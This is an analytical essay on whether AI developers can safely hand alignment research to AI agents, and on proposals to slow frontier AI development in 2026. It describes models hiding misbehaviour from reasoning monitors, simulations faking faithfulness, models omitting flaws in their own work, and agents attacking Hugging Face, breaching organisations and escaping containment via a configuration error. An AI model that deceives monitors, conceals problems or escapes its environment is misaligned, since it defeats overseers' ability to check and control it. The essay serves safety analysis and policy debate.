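Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, compares the AI with the people it would replace. In a February 2025 post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he says a developer has passed the buck once agents do most of its AI software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This can happen without any formal decision. Agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks in a day have done 5,000 working days of research. A person may still approve deployments, but she wouldn't notice if the safety results were fake.

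The developer might ask the agents to build safe superintelligence, or only to build a somewhat more capable successor that takes over the job. It could also ask them for advice on whether to trust them. Clymer argues that a handover improves safety if two conditions hold:

- **Capability.** The agents are better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task. The developer works with them for several months and tests them aggressively. For instance, it could remove a year of safety research from their training data and ask them to rediscover the results.
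- **Trust.** The agents are at least as trustworthy as those people, and will stay so until the task is finished.

Clymer expects trust to be harder to verify. He would prefer to show that the agents are roughly aligned and will watch each other for signs of change. As further protection, a developer could set up checks and balances that make it hard for agents to conspire, and reward agents that expose others' misbehaviour. It could also have agents study the handover under human supervision until more human work seems unlikely to change the conclusion.

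People aren't perfectly aligned with society's interests either, so Clymer compares AI with people instead of requiring it to be perfect. But under this comparison, a handover becomes easier to justify as the developer's own oversight gets worse. If its reviewers are so overloaded that they approve everything, its agents have a very low standard to beat. It would be fairer to compare the agents with the best human oversight that the developer could reasonably provide.

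Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of such plans, raised a more basic objection in the comments. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones, since training on their approval would reward the AI for exploiting the flaws in their judgement.

Clymer answered that this could be done in small steps. An AI that faithfully simulates an expert working for three months helps to build one that simulates six months of the expert's work, which helps to build one that simulates 12, and so on. Because each step is small, the main worry is that the next AI is only pretending to simulate the expert faithfully, and he thinks researchers can learn to detect that.

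Getting from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings. If each has a 95% chance of preserving the expert's judgement and honesty, the whole chain has a 70% chance. At 99% per doubling, it has a 93% chance. Clymer suggests that a varied group of simulations could notice and fix each other's faults, which would improve these odds, but they wouldn't notice a fault they all shared.

Other commenters asked what a developer should do when it catches a simulation planning to betray it. Training against the plan might only teach the simulation to hide it, and the developer couldn't easily tell if it had. One commenter proposed using the detector only to reject models, then training a new one by a different method. That puts much less pressure on models to fool the detector, although a developer that kept rejecting and retraining models could eventually select one that the detector misses.

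Clymer conceded his chain was probably a poor method and said he had described it mainly to make the disagreement concrete. He expects developers to instead train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers and add a little AI-assisted oversight at the end. His case therefore depends on whether these methods can produce reliable judgement on fuzzy tasks.

### Two routes to reliable work on fuzzy tasks

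The first route is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on tasks that people can mark and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. People can't reliably mark such designs, so developers train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The two tasks seem closely related, and the agent may learn a lot about why models lie. But if the existing tests miss a subtle kind of deception, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design experiments that miss it.

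Success on other fuzzy tasks doesn't show that the skill has carried over. Models write well, for example, but people can judge writing, so developers can train for it directly. To find out whether an agent has learned to judge safety evidence, somebody has to mark its judgements, and the developer relied on the skill carrying over because nobody could do that. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or get better at marking the difficult task itself.

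The second route, scalable oversight, aims to improve marking by using AI to help people judge AI. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue over whether a safety assessment is sound, and a person has to judge only the point that decides the dispute. That point may still be hard to judge. The agents might disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the next large one. Experts might disagree too, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

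Debate can still be useful if the smaller question is easier than the original. Combining the answers is a separate problem. The answers are probabilities that depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods don't handle this dependence well. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them. He is more hopeful about work at the level of top human experts, since the people judging it would be much closer to the AI in ability.

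Neither route has yet produced an agent that a developer could trust with the overall design. Unless researchers learn to predict generalisation from theory, they need better oversight to check whether it has worked, so a failure of oversight would undermine both routes.

### Early success and complacency

Leike is more optimistic. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, which Transformer published in April 2026, reports his view that models across the industry have become more aligned with every generation. But in January he had conceded that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman.

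Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in a chatbot or a limited assistant is very little evidence about more capable systems that work independently. Greenblatt pointed out that training can discourage models from mentioning problems in their own work, because they lose reward for it. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 had found glaring problems in its work that it hadn't mentioned but identified immediately when asked. A second agent could do the asking, but for a new kind of design somebody has to know what to ask.

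Transformer also asked researchers how they would test whether a model was ready to do alignment research on its own. They knew of no public benchmark for this, and the field had not agreed on what would be good enough, so a developer that declared its agents ready would have been applying its own standard.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post whose author had written a paper on the subject, warns that early successes may leave little margin for error if the agents then suddenly fail. A handover to AI of roughly human ability might go well at first and make people complacent. For example, a developer might check every design from one generation of agents, find no serious flaws, and check only half of the next generation's. But its confidence would be based on designs that people could evaluate. If people can't follow the later designs, the developer may keep finding no flaws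 even as the real number rises.

Carlsmith shares the concern about complacency and stresses that human work matters a great deal before automation. A developer could guard against complacency by requiring new evidence for each generation of agents, so that a good track record alone never leads to less checking.

### Questions about values

No experiment could confirm the answers to some alignment questions. Suppose a patient asks a model for reassurance the night before an operation. An answer that leaves out the risks could be kind or sycophantic, depending on what the patient already knows and wants to know. Agents can run and score ten thousand such conversations, but the scores depend on where somebody has drawn the line between kindness and sycophancy. If the agents also drew that line, and put it in the wrong place, their scores would not reveal the mistake.

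That is a strong objection to handing over the whole design but a weak one to handing over most of it. No set of principles settles every case in advance, so an agent that applies them needs some discretion, as a civil servant does. A developer can reasonably grant that discretion where the agent's choices are predictable and people can find and reverse the bad ones. These conditions are harder to meet with models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

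People also disagree about values, and they may be no better at such questions than an AI. The better reason to let them draw the line is that they have to live with the result. Leaving these decisions to people need not take much time, because a developer can settle many of them before the agents start work.

### Decisions that people keep

A developer can hand over some decisions and keep others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that deferring completely to AI on particular tasks will probably become important well before developers defer on everything.

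Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will reserve for humans, however capable their agents become. The proposed examples include weakening the oversight of agents and choosing which version of a model to develop further. Companies would also report every case where an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

To protect design authority, the list should also include changes to the safety argument and the standards of evidence. Otherwise people could keep all their approval rights while agents lowered the standard a design has to meet.

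A list shows who makes a decision but not whether they exercise any judgement, so Pistillo and colleagues pair it with tests of whether reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws. American clinical laboratories already work under a similar rule. They must process samples whose results only the testers know, mixed in with patients' samples, and they face penalties if they fail. No AI developer has published such a test of the people who review its agents. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

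Such tests need many cases. If reviewers reject all 20 flawed designs in a test, their true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is at least 99%, they would have to reject about 300 flawed designs in a row. An airport screener sees that many bags in a short time, but a developer might approve only ten major designs a year. Developers could get more cases by sharing old designs whose flaws are now known.

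The results would probably overstate how well reviewers catch flaws, since people check more carefully when they suspect a test. Somebody would also have to think of each planted flaw, so the test would miss the unfamiliar errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect from AI. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a related experiment, which would give safety researchers faulty outputs or a faulty model without telling them. Its author now thinks that this research plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. A bad score would still be informative, because reviewers who miss simple planted flaws are unlikely to catch subtle real ones.

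### One proposed training scheme

Suppose a developer's overall design relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. An agent proposes a scheme that trains the next model to check its plans before it writes anything down. In trials on small models, the scheme cuts misbehaviour in audits from 4% to 2%, and it would shorten training by three weeks. But the models write down less of their reasoning, so the monitors have less to read. The drop in the audits could mean that the models are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehaviour better.

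Each standard would require different evidence before the developer used the scheme on a full-size model.

| Standard | Evidence the developer would need |
|---|---|
| Output-focused evaluation | The results hold up in repeat trials and in audits the agent has never seen. When researchers give a small model a known bad motive, the scheme removes the motive and doesn't just hide it. |
| Process-focused evaluation | The agent's earlier proposals on similar questions held up over time, its transcripts show no objection that it found and left out, and tests for scheming find nothing. |
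| Clymer's conditions | The agent judges old proposals with known outcomes better than the developer's best people do, and there are grounds to trust it until the next model is finished. |
| Reliability on fuzzy tasks | Researchers have shown that skill at predicting audit results carries over to judging what the audits mean, or that debate leads non-experts to the verdicts of experts. |
| Reserved decisions | A person approves the scheme because it weakens monitoring, and people with her role have rejected most planted flaws in similar proposals. |

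The developer could collect the output-focused evidence in a few weeks, with agents doing nearly all the work. That evidence might be enough to reject the scheme, if the bad motive survived in the small models, but not to approve it, because somebody would still have to judge whether a large model will respond as the small ones did. The agent's record may not help much either, because fifty successful proposals for cleaning data faster are weak evidence of its judgement on a question like this.

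Nobody has yet produced the evidence in the third and fourth rows for any AI. For now, the developer could let agents run every small trial but should leave the decision about the full-size model to people who understand why the design needs the monitors. Those people might reasonably refuse the scheme and give up the three weeks, or ask the agent for a version that keeps the reasoning readable.

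Meeting Clymer's conditions would take much longer, since he wants a developer to work with the agents for several months first. By the time the agents pass, the developer will probably have more capable ones that nobody has tested for as long. The developer would have to give the design to the older agents or start testing again, unless it had held back the newer ones until the tests finished.

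## Slowing capabilities so that human-led research can keep up

Human-led alignment research is too slow only relative to capabilities research, so developers can also close the gap by slowing capabilities research. In the illustrative race, capabilities research went twice as fast, so alignment research had to go five times faster to finish in time. That was impossible while people kept a fifth of the work. If capabilities research returned to its old pace, alignment research would have to go only 2.5 times faster, finishing ten years of work in four. People could then keep their fifth of the work if agents did the rest four times faster.

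Capabilities research wouldn't have to slow down even that much. With agents ten times as fast as people, the alignment work takes 2.8 years, so it finishes in time if capabilities research runs at no more than about 1.4 times its old pace. Slowing capabilities research from 2 to 1.4 times its old pace therefore achieves as much as cutting the human share of alignment research from 20% to 11%. Developers could instead keep the double speed but pause all capabilities research for about ten months, which is how late the alignment work would otherwise be.

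### From one company to every country

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

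Anthropic's chief executive did so in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He was worried by AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and by the attack on Hugging Face. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He didn't propose to halt training. He thought that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, and he suggested three steps:

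1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

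Amodei's later estimates of the gaps between competitors give a rough idea of how much time each step could gain. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leader that stopped alone would delay the dangerous level by a few months at best, because the runner-up would then reach it. If all the US developers stopped together, they could gain up to 6 to 12 months before a Chinese developer caught up.

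The alignment team in the example needs about ten months. One company couldn't give it that much time by slowing down alone, but all the US companies together might. The year or two that Amodei wants would probably require China to slow down too, or US export controls on chips to widen the US lead. He supports both talks with China and export controls. These limits assume that the followers keep their pace when the leaders stop. If the followers depend on copying the leaders, they would also slow down, and the delay would last longer.

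The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer delay, in which action by the US and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. Ten extra years would be enough for all the alignment work in the example, even without help from AI.

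### A waiting period between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines principles for US legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety work.

The wait delays capabilities research by less than its full length, because the developer can carry on with its previous model. Suppose research goes *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *W* days, the old model does work that the new one would have done in *W*/*g* days, so

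delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*g*).

| Research speed with the new model, relative to the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The waiting rule slows a developer little while each model is only slightly better than the last, and most when models improve explosively. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Even if every model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would hardly be a limit, since it would allow 26.

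People also need the time to study the new model. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not into 14. (METR was measuring the pace of research, so the examination of a single model might be quicker.)

During the wait, the exemption for safety work gives alignment research better agents than capabilities research has, which helps alignment research catch up. But people understand the newest model least. A developer that lets it redesign the safety plan in its first two weeks would be delegating the most sensitive work to the agent it has the least reason to trust. The developer could avoid this by giving the new model only bounded subproblems until the wait is over.

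### Waiting for an argument

A fixed delay ends on schedule whether or not researchers have learned anything. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wanted a condition tied to safety, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

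One possible condition for continuing a frontier training run is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If developers had to meet this condition, capabilities work would pause until the alignment argument was ready, and people could take the time they needed over the overall design without falling behind.

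But the developer can also end the wait by accepting a weaker argument. A case for training is also harder to judge than a case for deployment, because the model doesn't exist yet and all the evidence comes from earlier ones. So somebody other than the developer should decide whether the case is good enough. Amodei's principles are a step toward this. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards didn't match those capabilities.

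### Who supported a slowdown and who opposed it

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already described the obstacle. Industry leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but none could risk slowing down alone. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's second essay with a different proposal, flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

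President Trump opposed a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that his administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

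Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office". He also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour.

His concern about officials is reasonable where regulators can block a training run at their discretion. It applies less to a waiting period, because officials decide little beyond whether to extend it. A start-up would have to wait only if it trained a model that advanced the frontier, though the cost of audits and risk assessments could still favour large companies.

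Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely, but doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

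### What developers stopped in 2026

Developers accepted several delays in 2026. Axios reported OpenAI's August pause, and Reuters reported that the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved. Anthropic described its summer measures in a post on 31 August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers OpenAI's second pause, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* covers Anthropic's latest delay.

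| Developer | What it stopped or put off | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
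| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra released in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

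OpenAI ended its September pause after improving its containment. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these, cut off internet access for frontier training, and restarted on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several more vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The repairs made it harder for an agent to escape, but they didn't address the alignment problem of why one had tried.

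Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a company can slow down without an alarming incident prompting it. The company says it acted to improve the next model's security and alignment, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and UA.News reports that more than 100 other employees are joining them.

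Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's November essay presented the delay as leadership even though the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risk factors in its October share filing. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. Customers therefore kept getting new models while a training run they couldn't see moved to January.

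That is a fair criticism of the publicity, but the delay can still be real and set a developer back. Tech Trenches cites a longer delay, from February to June, when Anthropic held back Mythos and, by Amodei's account, probably lost much of its several-month lead. Developers have thus accepted delays of weeks, and in one case about four months, sometimes without an incident to prompt them. Nobody has yet accepted a delay close to the ten months the example requires. The government has also imposed delays. Fortune reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

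### Rivals that keep going

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Releases don't show how fast a company is training its next model, but these give competitors little reason to think Google is holding back.

An older proposal would reduce the disadvantage of stopping first. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, suggested that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause as well. Under such a scheme, the Hugging Face attack might have stopped the whole industry for two weeks, and OpenAI would not have fallen behind. Amodei similarly said that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it. But the scheme would also give each developer a reason to test less thoroughly, because a failed test would stop everyone, including itself.

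Governments could require the pause instead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more pessimistic about international agreements. It doesn't rule out extraordinary efforts, though, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and countries have made efforts on that scale before.

### Checking that a slowdown is real

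Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and Tech Trenches points out that outsiders won't see when pretraining starts either. The share filing gives some assurance, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the filing is still the company's own account, and the company decides when its security and alignment are good enough to continue.

Embedded evaluators could check such claims from inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, however, the evaluators haven't received full employee access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

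Some promises are also easier to check than others. A large pretraining run occupies many chips for a long time, so an evaluator with access to the computing records could probably tell whether it had started. To check the 14-day rule, she would have to know what each task was for. If 1% of the new model's tasks break the rule and she inspects 200 at random, she has an 87% chance of picking at least one violation. But many violations would look like safety work, because safety and capabilities research overlap so much. If half of them do, her chance of recognising one falls to 63%.

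The problem is harder between countries because an evaluator can't simply work in a rival government's laboratory. This is why Amodei makes his third step conditional on verification.

### How developers use the time

Capabilities research continues during a delay in training. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research at Anthropic has continued and will make up for part of the delay, but by no means all. If larger training runs account for a third of AI progress, as Greenblatt guesses, six weeks without them would set capabilities back by about two weeks, assuming other research continued at full speed. The alignment team in the example needs about 42 weeks. Moving staff out of capabilities research makes the setback longer, but nobody has measured by how much.

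So far, much of the delay has gone to security. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during that time. Those fixes make it harder to steal a model and perhaps harder for a model to escape. Researchers can't learn from them whether the model is pursuing hidden aims, or whether the overall design would work on a more capable model.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense for a related reason. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both, and he calls them an almost endless "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. This is a good argument for taking the extra time now that developers have models worth studying, but only if they assign people and computing power to studying them.

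A slowdown doesn't keep people in charge of the design either. Agents can go on taking over decisions while a training run waits, and a developer might use the delay to set up more automation. But the delay gives the developer less reason to replace people. In the 50-week project, agents could have saved 6.3 weeks by making the design decisions that people made. If the next training run can't start for six weeks anyway, the developer gains almost nothing by taking those decisions away from people.

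Even a very long slowdown might only postpone the handover. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors says that by the end of the scenario "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". He adds that it may be very hard to make AI competent enough at philosophy for this, and that he wishes the team had thought about the problem more carefully. On this view, people would use the extra years to find out which AI systems they can trust with alignment design.
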